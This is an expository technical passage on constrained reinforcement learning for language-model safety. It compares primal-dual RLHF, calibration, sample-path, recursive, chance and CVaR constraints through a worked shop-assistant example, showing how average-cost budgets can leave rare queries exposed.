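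Many earlier proofs needed to assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Lu and colleagues remove this assumption, which for single questions to a language model would require every possible prompt to occur in training with positive frequency. They prove that the final policy misses each constraint by at most $\varepsilon$ and count the policy-gradient evaluations this takes. If the developer almost fully solves for the best policy in each round, a tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ takes about 100 times as many evaluations. With one policy update per round and a good starting policy, it takes about 3,200 times as many. These results cover policies stored as tables and a simple class called log-linear policies, but not neural networks.

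Not every "provably convergent" method has a guarantee for the last policy. Du and colleagues' primal–dual DPO, from October 2025, trains a model for each successive value of the Lagrange multiplier, estimates the model's average cost by asking people whether sampled responses are safe, and updates the multiplier. It returns one of the trained models, picked uniformly at random, so the theorem bounds an average over rounds, with extra error terms for the limited preference data and cost estimates. Besides Slater's condition, the theorem assumes that the developer knows an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. In the shop example, answering only type A earns 0.71 and uses none of the 0.010 cost budget, so the optimal multiplier can't exceed $(1.02-0.71)/0.010=31$.

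Du and colleagues trained the models in their experiments with simpler procedures that the theorem doesn't directly cover. One version fixed $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another started from the model trained with $\lambda=2$ and adjusted $\lambda$ using an existing cost model instead of new human labels.

### Safe RLHF's experiment

Dai and colleagues trained a language model with a primal–dual method in 2023. They updated the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and estimated the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. They deployed the last model from each training run and had no theorem about its cost.

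Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that often answered harmful requests, in three rounds. Each round used new responses, new human labels, newly trained reward and cost models, and a full run of primal–dual training. The second and third rounds also used prompts that researchers had found by attacking the model (red-teaming). On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also rated the final model as more helpful.

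The adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ wasn't the only cause of this fall, since the red-teaming prompts and fresh labels also changed from round to round. In a separate comparison that better isolates the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

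The final rate of 2.45% is an average over evaluation prompts, which included prompts written for 14 categories of harm, so it doesn't rule out a much higher rate in one category. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories and all the harmful responses were in one of them, 34% of the responses in that category would be harmful.

### Finding one price without retraining

Chittepu and colleagues avoid oscillation by not training the policy. Their July 2026 method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), samples several responses to each calibration prompt from the unchanged model and uses them to estimate $g(\lambda)$ for the problem with a KL penalty. This function is convex, so a binary search finds the multiplier $\lambda$ at which its slope is zero. The system then uses that $\lambda$ in the score $r-\lambda c$ to choose among sampled responses to each new query.

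In the shop, the search would find a Lagrange multiplier of about 15.8 for $\beta=1$. Chittepu and colleagues treat this multiplier as the solution of the expected-cost problem when the system picks the best of several responses, but that policy differs from the one used to calibrate the multiplier. Suppose the model answers each question half of the time and the shop picks the best of eight responses. The assistant answers 99.6% of the gas questions, because it refuses only if all eight samples are refusals, whereas the policy used for calibration answers 89%. The average cost of the best-of-eight policy is 0.009, below the budget of 0.010, but the expected cost for people who ask about gas rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

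A missing type of query has a larger effect. There is a 37% chance that 100 random calibration prompts include no question about poisonous gas. If the other types appear in their usual proportions, their average cost is below the budget even at $\lambda=0$, so the search returns that value. The resulting policy answers virtually every gas question, and its true average cost is 0.0138, or 38% over budget. Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration prompts and later use. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher values of $\lambda$ that result. Resampling helps with ordinary sampling error but can't add a type of question that the original set lacks.

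They also prove that the estimated price approaches the right one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the constants in the bound are very large. With rewards up to 10, costs up to 0.50, prices up to 20 and $\beta=1$, it takes about $10^{74}$ responses per prompt to reduce the error term for a limited number of responses to 0.001. A few hundred responses would estimate the shop's answer rates well, so the theorem is better evidence that the method converges than of how many samples it needs.

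Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated Lagrange multiplier as a heuristic for methods that build a response token by token, because choosing tokens by their scores does not reproduce the optimal distribution over complete responses. In their tests on 1,024 prompts, picking the best of several complete responses balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but a model trained with Safe RLHF did better still.

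Those comparisons used learned reward and cost models as judges. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same kinds of responses, the choice of $\lambda$ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned judges. The choice of $\lambda$ may also have mattered more under the learned judges because they resemble the scorers that selected the responses, since both learned from similar human labels.

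### Which quantity does each method bound?

| Method | What the guarantee bounds | Which policy it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard primal–dual training | Cost averaged over queries, responses and rounds | One picked at random from all rounds |
| Primal–dual DPO (Du and colleagues) | The same average, with added estimation errors | One picked at random from all rounds |
| Learning without cancellation (Müller and colleagues (2024)) | Total excess of each round's average cost over the budget | All policies used during learning |
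| Last-iterate training (Lu and colleagues) | Average cost over starting states and the policy's choices | The final policy |
| Optimistic training (Li and colleagues) | Distance from the optimal policy, averaged over queries | The final policy |
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | Nothing proved; measured harm averaged over test prompts | The final policy |
| LARA (Chittepu and colleagues) | Error in the price for an average-cost budget | The policy defined by that price |

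Li and colleagues' theorem comes closest to a statement about individual queries because it limits the KL divergence between the final policy's responses and the optimal policy's, but only on average over queries. If that average is 0.001, the divergence for type D, which makes up 1% of queries, can be as high as 0.1. Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to limit the difference in probability, would then allow the assistant's answer rate for gas questions to be up to 22 percentage points from the optimum.

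Even with no error, the optimal policy would concentrate its harm on type D. Without the penalty, type D has an expected cost of 0.50 in every round of the shop's cycle, whether or not that round's policy meets the budget. Stopping the cycle would stabilize how often the assistant answers questions about drain cleaner, but it would change nothing for people who ask about gas.

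## Does the budget hold within one conversation or one run?

In some processes, harmless steps balance harmful ones within a single conversation or agent run if it is long enough, so the budget holds for each user and not only on average across users. In others, a run can settle into a region where every step is harmful, and only other users' runs bring the average down.

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, study a limit that applies to each run. A policy meets their *sample-path constraint* if, with probability one, the long-run average cost of a run is at most $d$:

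$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\;\le\;d.$$

If a run's average never settles, the limit superior is the highest level the average keeps returning to. The expected-cost version takes the expectation of the sum, so it averages over runs as well as over time.

### When a long run averages out

A *recurrent class* is a set of states that a process never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* calls a problem *unichain* if there is exactly one such class under every deterministic stationary policy.

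With a stationary policy and one recurrent class, the two constraints are the same. Each time the process returns to a given state in the class, the future has the same probabilities as before, so the run divides into independent cycles. By the law of large numbers, the average over many cycles converges to its expected value. Almost every run therefore has the same long-run average cost, which is also the expectation over runs. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) draws the same conclusion for problems with infinitely many actions and unbounded costs.

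If queries to the shop's assistant arrive independently, the average cost over 1,000 queries under the optimal policy for a budget of 0.010 is usually within about 0.003 of the budget. Over a million queries, it is usually within about 0.0001.

This does not limit the cost of any one step, because the assistant still answers every gas question at a cost of 0.50, however long the run. It also guarantees little about a short run. If a customer asked ten questions drawn independently from the same mix, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one was about gas, and the average cost per question in that conversation would then be at least 0.05, five times the budget.

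The policy also has to be stationary. The shop's mixture policy, drawn once at deployment, meets the expected-cost constraint but violates the sample-path constraint with probability 12.5%, even though the queries never get stuck.

### When runs settle in different places

Suppose long conversations with another assistant settle on one of two subjects, after which the customer never changes the subject again. Half settle on laundry, where every response has a cost of 0 and, for simplicity, a reward of 0. The other half settle on strong chemicals, where a full answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.2 per turn, and a cautious answer has a reward and a cost of 0. The budget is 0.1.

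Let $u$ be the share of turns on which the assistant gives a full answer about chemicals. The expected average reward is $\tfrac12\cdot 2u=u$, and the expected average cost is $\tfrac12\cdot 0.2u=0.1u$. The best policy therefore has $u=1$, which exactly meets the budget.

| Limit of 0.1 on | Full answers about chemicals | Average reward | Cost per turn in a laundry conversation | Cost per turn in a chemicals conversation |
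|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected average cost | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| average cost of each run | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| cost of each response | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every conversation about chemicals has twice the budgeted cost. Longer ones still exceed the budget because the harmless turns that bring the average down are in other people's conversations. The sample-path constraint prevents this, but it halves the reward and leaves half of the overall budget unused.

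As with a class of queries, the bound on average harm in one kind of run is the budget divided by that kind's share of all runs. If one conversation in ten were about chemicals, those conversations could average up to ten times as much harm per turn as the budget allows overall.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) give the example of a file server where a user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed of 416 kB per second is useful to the server's operator, but no user gets that speed, and a user cares about the chance of a fast connection. Brázdil and colleagues add that work on constrained MDPs has mostly focused on restricted classes such as unichain problems. The most cited theory therefore tends to exclude cases where a single run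 can differ from the average.

Ross and Varadarajan found that the two constraints have different feasible and optimal policies in many nontrivial problems. Under the expected-cost constraint, there may be no optimal or even nearly optimal stationary policy. They prove that nearly optimal stationary policies do exist under the sample-path constraint if the constraint can be met and the problem is *communicating*, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other.

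A small example shows why stationary policies may be only nearly optimal. An agent earns 2 per step at a cost of 0.2 in one place, and earns nothing at no cost in another. Moving between them takes a step that costs 0.2 and earns nothing. With a budget of 0.1 per step, the agent should spend about half its time in each place and move as rarely as possible. If it moves once in each direction per thousand steps, it earns 0.996 per step on average. A stationary policy can get arbitrarily close to 1 by moving less often, but if it never moves, the agent is stuck in one place. A policy with memory can reach 1 by making each stay longer than the last. The agent could also toss a coin at the start and stay in one place forever. It would then earn an expected 1 per step and meet the expected-cost constraint, but half its runs would cost twice the budget.

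Ross and Varadarajan's 1991 sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extends the result to problems where runs can settle in different regions. If any policy meets the sample-path constraint, some stationary (memoryless) policy meets it with a reward arbitrarily close to the best. The proof splits the states into the largest possible recurrent classes and the transient states, which a run eventually leaves for good. So a memoryless policy can more easily achieve near-best reward under the sample-path constraint than under the looser limit on expected cost.

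### Haviv's example

In ordinary MDPs, an optimal policy is still optimal from any state it reaches. This is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, and it lets an algorithm work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail under an expected-cost constraint when a process has several recurrent classes.

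In his example, a process must spend at most 12.5% of its time in "bad" states, on average over runs. From the starting state, half of the runs go to chain 1, where there is nothing to decide, the reward is zero and the process spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other half reach a state $y$ with two actions. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, where the reward is \$10 per step and the process spends 5% of its time in bad states. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, where the reward is \$20 per step and the process spends 10% of its time in bad states.

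From the start, $a$ gives an average of $0.5\times(0.20+0.05)=12.5\%$, which is exactly the limit. Action $b$ gives 15%, so any chance of choosing it would raise the average above the limit, and the only feasible policy is to choose $a$. But for a process that begins at $y$, action $b$ gives 10%, which is within the limit, and earns twice as much as $a$, so the policy that is optimal from the start isn't optimal from $y$.

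Averaging across runs made the policy too harmful in one region in the conversations about chemicals, but here it makes the policy too cautious. Unavoidable harm in chain 1 uses up most of the allowance, which leaves little for people who never enter that chain.

Haviv recommended sample-path constraints, which avoid this problem because a limit that every run has to meet also applies to the runs that pass through $y$. But he pointed out that no policy in his own example meets a sample-path limit of 12.5%, because under every policy half of the runs enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states.

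Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the policy is still optimal at $y$, but for a different limit. Suppose that a run reaches $y$ with probability $P$, and that the other runs have an average cost of $\bar c$. The limit that applies at $y$ is then

$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-P)\,\bar c}{P}.$$

In Haviv's example, the limit becomes $(0.125-0.5\times 0.20)/0.5=0.05$, which only action $a$ meets. In the conversations about chemicals, the same formula gives $(0.1-0)/0.5=0.2$, so the limit doubles once the subject turns out to be chemicals. Adjusting the limit in this way recovers a form of Bellman's principle.

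Chong and colleagues use a lottery example to show why this answer doesn't fully satisfy them. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. If they don't win the lottery, their best plan within this limit leaves them broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the formula gives a limit of 1,020% after a win. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit no longer constrains a winner. The optimal plan is then to squander everything, which is feasible only because winning is so unlikely.

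Such decisions depend on things that might have happened but didn't. Chong and colleagues connect this to *time consistency*, a topic in economics and risk theory. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is optimal given the history so far.

Their advice is to constrain only what a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, that means separate limits of 12.5% in chains 2 and 3 and none in chain 1. Action $b$ is then optimal both from the start and from $y$. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the limit exists. If it exists because total harm matters, as with pollution in a river, the advice fails, since the overall average rises to 15%. If it exists to protect each person, nobody in chain 1 is worse off, and those who reach $y$ still get the protection the limit was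 meant to give.

### Limits at every reachable history

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same problem in robots with incomplete information. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden from the policy, so the policy acts on a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, which it updates after every observation.

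Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The limit on the expected cost is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time reports rocks in tunnel A, which raises the expected cost of going through it to 8. The optimal policy under the expected-cost constraint still sends the rover in, because the other reading was equally likely and would have lowered the expected cost to 2, so the average over both readings is 5, which meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

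To prevent it, they require every history $h_t$ that the policy can reach to satisfy

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^\pi(b_t)\le d.$$

$W(h_t)$ is the expected discounted cost of the steps taken so far, given the information available to the rover at each step, and $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected future cost under the current belief $b_t$. After a report of rocks, the first term is 0 and the second is 8, so the rover is not allowed to enter tunnel A.

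These *recursively constrained* problems therefore always have a deterministic optimal policy if any policy meets the constraints. If an optimal policy chooses randomly between two actions, the histories that follow each action must meet the limit on their own, so the policy could always take the more rewarding action and still satisfy every constraint. The recursive constraints also restore Bellman's principle, provided the state includes the remaining budget.

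The constraint still allows harm that the policy can't foresee. If the sensor reports no rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 2, so the rover may enter. But in one out of five such cases the tunnel is rocky, and the cost is 10, twice the limit.

Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm, ARCS, with methods for the expected-cost constraint, including CGCP, a primal–dual method. They also ran a version of CGCP that replans after every step. They counted a trial as a violation if the expected cost of the steps taken so far exceeded the limit.

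| Problem and limit | Method | Violations | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave, 5 | CGCP | 51% | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| | CGCP with replanning | 0% | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| | ARCS | 0% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Larger cave, 1 | CGCP | 50% | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| | CGCP with replanning | 31% | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| | ARCS | 0% | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Rover collecting rock samples, 1 | CGCP | 41% | 11.98 | 1.00 |
| | CGCP with replanning | 18% | 9.64 | 0.99 |
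| | ARCS | 0% | 11.77 | 0.95 |

CGCP kept the average cost close to the limit, as intended, but exceeded the limit in about half of the trials. Replanning at each step doesn't reliably fix this. In the simplified cave, the rover heads for tunnel A because, under the first plan, it will enter regardless of what the sensor reports. The new plan then turns it back, and it earns less reward than if it had taken the other route from the start.

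Ho and colleagues designed the two caves to show the problem, so the rover that collects samples is the more independent test. In that test, the stricter constraint reduced the reward by less than 2%. In a larger version it reduced the reward by 39%, though part of that may be because ARCS searches large problems less efficiently. Even when the limit was too high to have any effect, ARCS did worse than CGCP on some problems.

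Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a slightly different limit. After every reachable history, the expected cost from that point on must not exceed a threshold for the current state. Costs already incurred don't count. Suppose the threshold is 1 everywhere, the first step costs 0.5, and after that step half of the runs cost another 1 while the other half cost nothing more. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost from the start is 1, and the expected remaining cost never exceeds 1 afterwards, so the policy meets the limit. But the more expensive runs cost 1.5 in total, which Ho and colleagues' constraint would forbid.

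Separate thresholds for each state also work in Haviv's example. They would permit action $b$ if a developer accepted 20% in chain 1 and 15% at the start but insisted on 12.5% at $y$.

A policy may need memory to do well under these limits. Gan and Mandal give an example with two equally likely starting states that both lead to a third. In the third state, one action has a reward and a cost of 1, and the other has neither. The threshold is 0 in the first starting state and 1 everywhere else. A stationary policy must act the same way in the third state wherever the run began, so it can never take the rewarded action. A policy that remembers the starting state can take it in the half of runs that begin in the second state.

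Finding even an approximately best stationary policy is NP-hard. Policies with memory form a larger class but are easier to search. Gan and Mandal's algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds one whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best and whose cost exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$. It carries forward a target for the remaining reward and cost, and updates this target after each step, instead of storing a decision for every history.

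### What this means for assistants and agents

The shop can treat its conversations as one endless process in which a new customer arrives whenever the last one leaves. That process keeps returning to the same starting point, so its long-run average converges, and the shop will almost certainly stay within a budget that its policy meets in expectation. A customer's process ends with the conversation, so the long-run guarantee doesn't cover it. In the example with two subjects, the shop's average converges to 0.1, but everyone who asks about chemicals gets 0.2 per turn, however many conversations the shop has.

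Conversations also reveal information, as the rover's sensor does. The cost of 0.50 for answering a question about poisonous gas could be an average over equal numbers of people who want to prevent an accident, at a cost of 0, and people who want to cause one, at a cost of 1. Suppose the assistant asks a customer why they want to know, and the reply makes it 80% likely that they want to cause an accident. The expected cost of a full answer is now 0.80. If a reassuring reply is just as common and lowers the expected cost to 0.20, the average is still 0.50, so an expected-cost budget of 0.50 for these conversations permits full answers after both replies. A recursive limit of 0.50 would require the assistant to refuse or give a safer answer after the suspicious reply.

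Discounting can weaken the budget further in long conversations. With a discount factor of 0.9, an answer that costs 0.50 and comes 20 turns after the first adds only 0.06 to the discounted total. A discount factor that suits rewards may therefore leave most of the harm late in a conversation uncounted, so a developer who wants the budget to cover the whole conversation shouldn't discount costs.

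Agents can also take actions they can't undo, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file. Such an action can move the run into a region it never leaves, so the average over a long run no longer protects the customer. For tasks where an agent must reach a goal and avoid an unsafe region, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) shows that a mixture of deterministic policies can be optimal. As with the shop's mixture policy, the policy drawn for a run may exceed the limit.

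All of these constraints also depend on a cost that captures the harm of a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. If the cost model scores each action separately, such a run may have a measured cost of zero and satisfy even a cost limit that applies at every history. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause it. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

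## Do limits on tail risk or on the probability of harm close the gap?

The average cost can be low despite rare but severe harm, so a developer might limit how often the cost exceeds a threshold or how high it is in the worst cases. Banks and insurers use both limits to control large losses. In a language model, these limits protect some people whom a limit on the average does not, but only if those people send a large enough share of the queries.

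### Limiting the probability of harm

A *chance constraint* requires the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold $t$ to be at most $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,y)>t\big]\le\delta.$$

In finance, the same limit is expressed as a bound on *value at risk* (VaR). The VaR for the worst fraction $\alpha$ is the lowest level that costs exceed with probability at most $\alpha$, so requiring it to be at most $t$ is the same as a chance constraint with $\delta=\alpha$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies this limit to the total cost of a run and describes it as a natural way to make a system safe.

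However, a chance constraint is still a budget on an average. The probability of exceeding $t$ is the average of a cost that is 1 if $c(x,y)>t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the budget for that average. The chance that a response to query $x$ costs more than $t$ can therefore be as high as $\delta/p(x)$. With a limit of 1%, every response to a query that makes up 1% of the traffic or less can cost more than $t$.

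The new cost also doesn't measure severity. Suppose the shop keeps its budget of 0.010 and adds a rule that at most 1% of responses may have a cost above 0.05. An answer about drain cleaner has a cost of 0.10 and one about poisonous gas has a cost of 0.50, but each counts as one violation. A gas answer earns ten times the reward of a drain cleaner answer, so the optimal policy uses the whole 1% to answer gas questions and refuses every question about drain cleaner. People who ask about gas still face an expected cost of 0.50.

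### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the costs in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q(u)\,du,$$

where the *quantile* $Q(u)$ is the lowest level such that at least a fraction $u$ of costs are at or below it. Under the shop's optimal policy for the average budget, 78% of interactions cost nothing, 20% cost 0.02, 1% cost 0.10 and 1% cost 0.50. The worst 1% are exactly the gas questions, so their CVaR is 0.50. The VaR for the same 1% is only 0.10, because 99% of interactions cost 0.10 or less.

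| Worst fraction | CVaR | Answers in the worst fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | gas |
| 2% | 0.30 | gas, drain cleaner |
| 5% | 0.132 | gas, drain cleaner, some bleach |
| 10% | 0.076 | gas, drain cleaner, more bleach |
| 100% | 0.010 | all interactions |

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. The two definitions agree when costs vary continuously, but not in the shop, where the costs at or above 0.10 include the drain cleaner answers as well as the gas answers and average 0.30 instead of 0.50. Papers also differ in whether $\alpha$ means the worst fraction or the rest, so a "level of 0.9" may refer to the worst tenth. Here $\alpha$ is always the worst fraction.

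### Which groups does a CVaR limit protect?

Another formula for CVaR shows who benefits from limiting it. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, restate a result by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The VaR is one value of $\eta$ that attains the minimum.

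Now take any class of interactions $A$ with frequency $p(A)\ge\alpha$. For every $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,|\,A]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\eta)_+\,|\,A\big]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(c-\eta)_+]}{p(A)}\;\le\;\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(c-\eta)_+]}{\alpha}.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over $\eta$ gives $\mathbb{E}[c\,|\,A]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)$. A CVaR limit of $\ell$ therefore keeps the average cost at or below $\ell$ in every class that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of interactions, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which classes matter. By the same argument, the overall average stays at or below $\ell$ when the mix of queries changes, as long as no query becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as frequent.

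This guarantee covers only classes with probability at least $\alpha$. With non-negative costs, the average cost in a smaller class can be as high as $\alpha\ell/p(A)$, the same bound as from an ordinary budget of $\alpha\ell$. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\ell$ is 0.10, that budget is 0.001. For a class that makes up 1 in 2,000 interactions, the bound is then 2, which gives no protection when costs go up to 1.

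The table compares the shop's best policies when the shop keeps the budget of 0.010 and adds one more limit. All of these policies answer every question about coffee and bleach.

| Additional limit | Drain cleaner answers | Gas answers | Expected cost for gas | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| at most 1% of responses cost over 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
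| at most 0.5% of responses cost over 0.05 | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| worst 5% cost at most 0.10 on average | 0% | 83% | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| worst 1% cost at most 0.10 on average | 75% | 0% | 0 | 0.97 |

Gas questions make up 1% of the traffic. If the shop limits the average cost of the worst 5% of traffic, that average also includes bleach answers, whose cost is only 0.02, so people who ask about gas still face an expected cost of 0.42. If it limits the worst 1% instead, the limit applies to gas questions as a class. The assistant could still answer a sixth of them by refusing every question about drain cleaner, but it would then earn only 0.93.

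If the assistant can also give a partial answer about gas, the limit doesn't force it to refuse. In this example, the partial answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0.10. Under the average budget alone, the assistant gives full answers about gas. Also limiting the cost of the worst 1% to 0.10 makes the partial answer optimal and frees enough of the budget to answer 62.5% of the questions about drain cleaner. The average reward falls from 1.02 to 1.00, and the expected cost for gas questions falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

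### Can training control the tail?

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that limits on tail risk or on the probability of harm matter in practice. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used three navigation tasks to test standard methods for keeping average cost within a budget, in this case 25 units per episode. Most of the policies exceeded the budget even on average. On the easiest task, one method averaged 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget.

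Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including two based on CVaR. On that navigation task, none of the policies they tested brought the worst tenth within the budget. As the penalties grew, the robots' reward fell to almost nothing, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of more than about 130.

Results were better for robots running under speed limits. The method Tetteh and Fleming adapted for the study kept the worst tenth of outcomes within the budget in every training run on three of the four tasks. Some policies trained only to keep average cost within a lower budget also succeeded, so a limit on CVaR wasn't essential.

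Tetteh and Fleming observe that the running robots could often complete an episode both safely and with a high reward, while the navigating robots rarely could. This fits the shop example, where a good partial answer lets the policy meet the limit with little loss of reward. But at least one method controlled the tail on every running task and none did on any navigation task, so something else about the two kinds of task may explain the difference.

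### The worst responses overall or to each query?

A developer can rank the interactions from all queries together, or rank only the responses to one query. In the shop, the worst 1% of all interactions are gas answers. Every response to the coffee question is harmless, so the worst 1% of those responses have zero cost.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduces risk-averse RLHF, which starts with ordinary training and then gradually discards the highest-scoring responses in each batch, until it updates the model only on the worst fraction. The method is meant to improve the tail but sets no limit on it. Each batch mixes different prompts, so the method ranks responses across prompts, and training concentrates on the prompts that produce the worst responses.

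In one test of risk-averse training, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44 with risk-averse training and −1.16 with ordinary RLHF. The standard deviations across three training runs were 0.51 and 0.37, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A larger model, GPT-J, also improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

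Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead rank the responses to each prompt separately. They work with rewards, so the tail consists of the lowest ones, and they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$. They describe risk-averse RLHF as having this objective too, but the algorithm that Chaudhary and colleagues use selects the worst responses from the whole batch.

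The formula by Liu and colleagues measures the tail for each prompt and then takes an ordinary average over prompts, so a few prompts can still account for most of the harm. Suppose the shop applies its budget of 0.010 to the cost version of this quantity, with $\alpha$ at 10%. If the assistant answers a question at least 10% of the time, the worst tenth of its responses to that question are all answers, and the question uses as much of the budget as if the assistant always answered it. Answering drain cleaner questions only 12.5% of the time therefore uses as much of the budget as always answering them.

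Under the new budget, the optimal policy answers just 1.25% of drain cleaner questions, but it still answers every question about gas, and the expected cost for gas stays at 0.50. To protect people who ask about gas, the shop would have to limit the tail for each query without averaging over queries afterwards.

Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. They trained it on five values of $\alpha$ and tested it on four values in between, mainly with a 70-million-parameter model. On a harmlessness task where higher scores are better, it scored 8.54 at $\alpha=0.2$, almost the same as a risk-averse model trained for that value, which scored 8.58. A model trained for $\alpha=0.9$ scored 5.57.

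The same results cast doubt on the adjustment's value. A fixed model trained for the strictest value, $\alpha=0.1$, scored 9.14 at $\alpha=0.8$, compared with 9.19 for the adjustable model. Permanent caution barely lowered the score on this task because the score measures only harmlessness. A test of the adjustable model's practical value would also need to measure how much a cautious setting reduces helpfulness.

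### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Choosing a threshold or a worst fraction leaves other parts of the distribution uncontrolled. *First-order stochastic dominance* covers every threshold at once by comparing a policy with a reference model. The policy's costs are stochastically smaller if

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[c>t]\le\Pr\nolimits_{\text{ref}}[c>t]\quad\text{for every }t.$$

Equivalently, every quantile of the policy's costs is at or below the same quantile for the reference model. The policy's average cost, VaR and CVaR are therefore no higher than the reference model's.

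With a KL penalty, a budget equal to the average cost of the shop's reference model let the assistant answer 69% of gas questions. Under dominance, the assistant could answer at most half of them, because the reference model answers only half.

But dominance compares the distribution of costs over all users combined. Suppose half of the gas questions concern bathrooms and half concern kitchens, and bathroom answers earn slightly higher rewards. A policy that answers all the bathroom questions and none of the kitchen questions has the same overall distribution of costs as one that answers half of each, but its expected cost for people who ask about bathrooms is 0.50 instead of 0.25.

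Chittepu and colleagues base their March 2026 method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), on this comparison. It ranks costs across prompts and responses together, and gives each quantile $q$ a weight $w(q)$. Let

$$G_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+dq,\qquad H_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\big(Q_\pi(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+dq.$$

$G_w$ adds up the quantiles where the new policy is safer than the reference model, and $H_w$ adds up those where it is more harmful. RAD maximises reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to $G_w\ge\Delta$ for a chosen margin $\Delta$.

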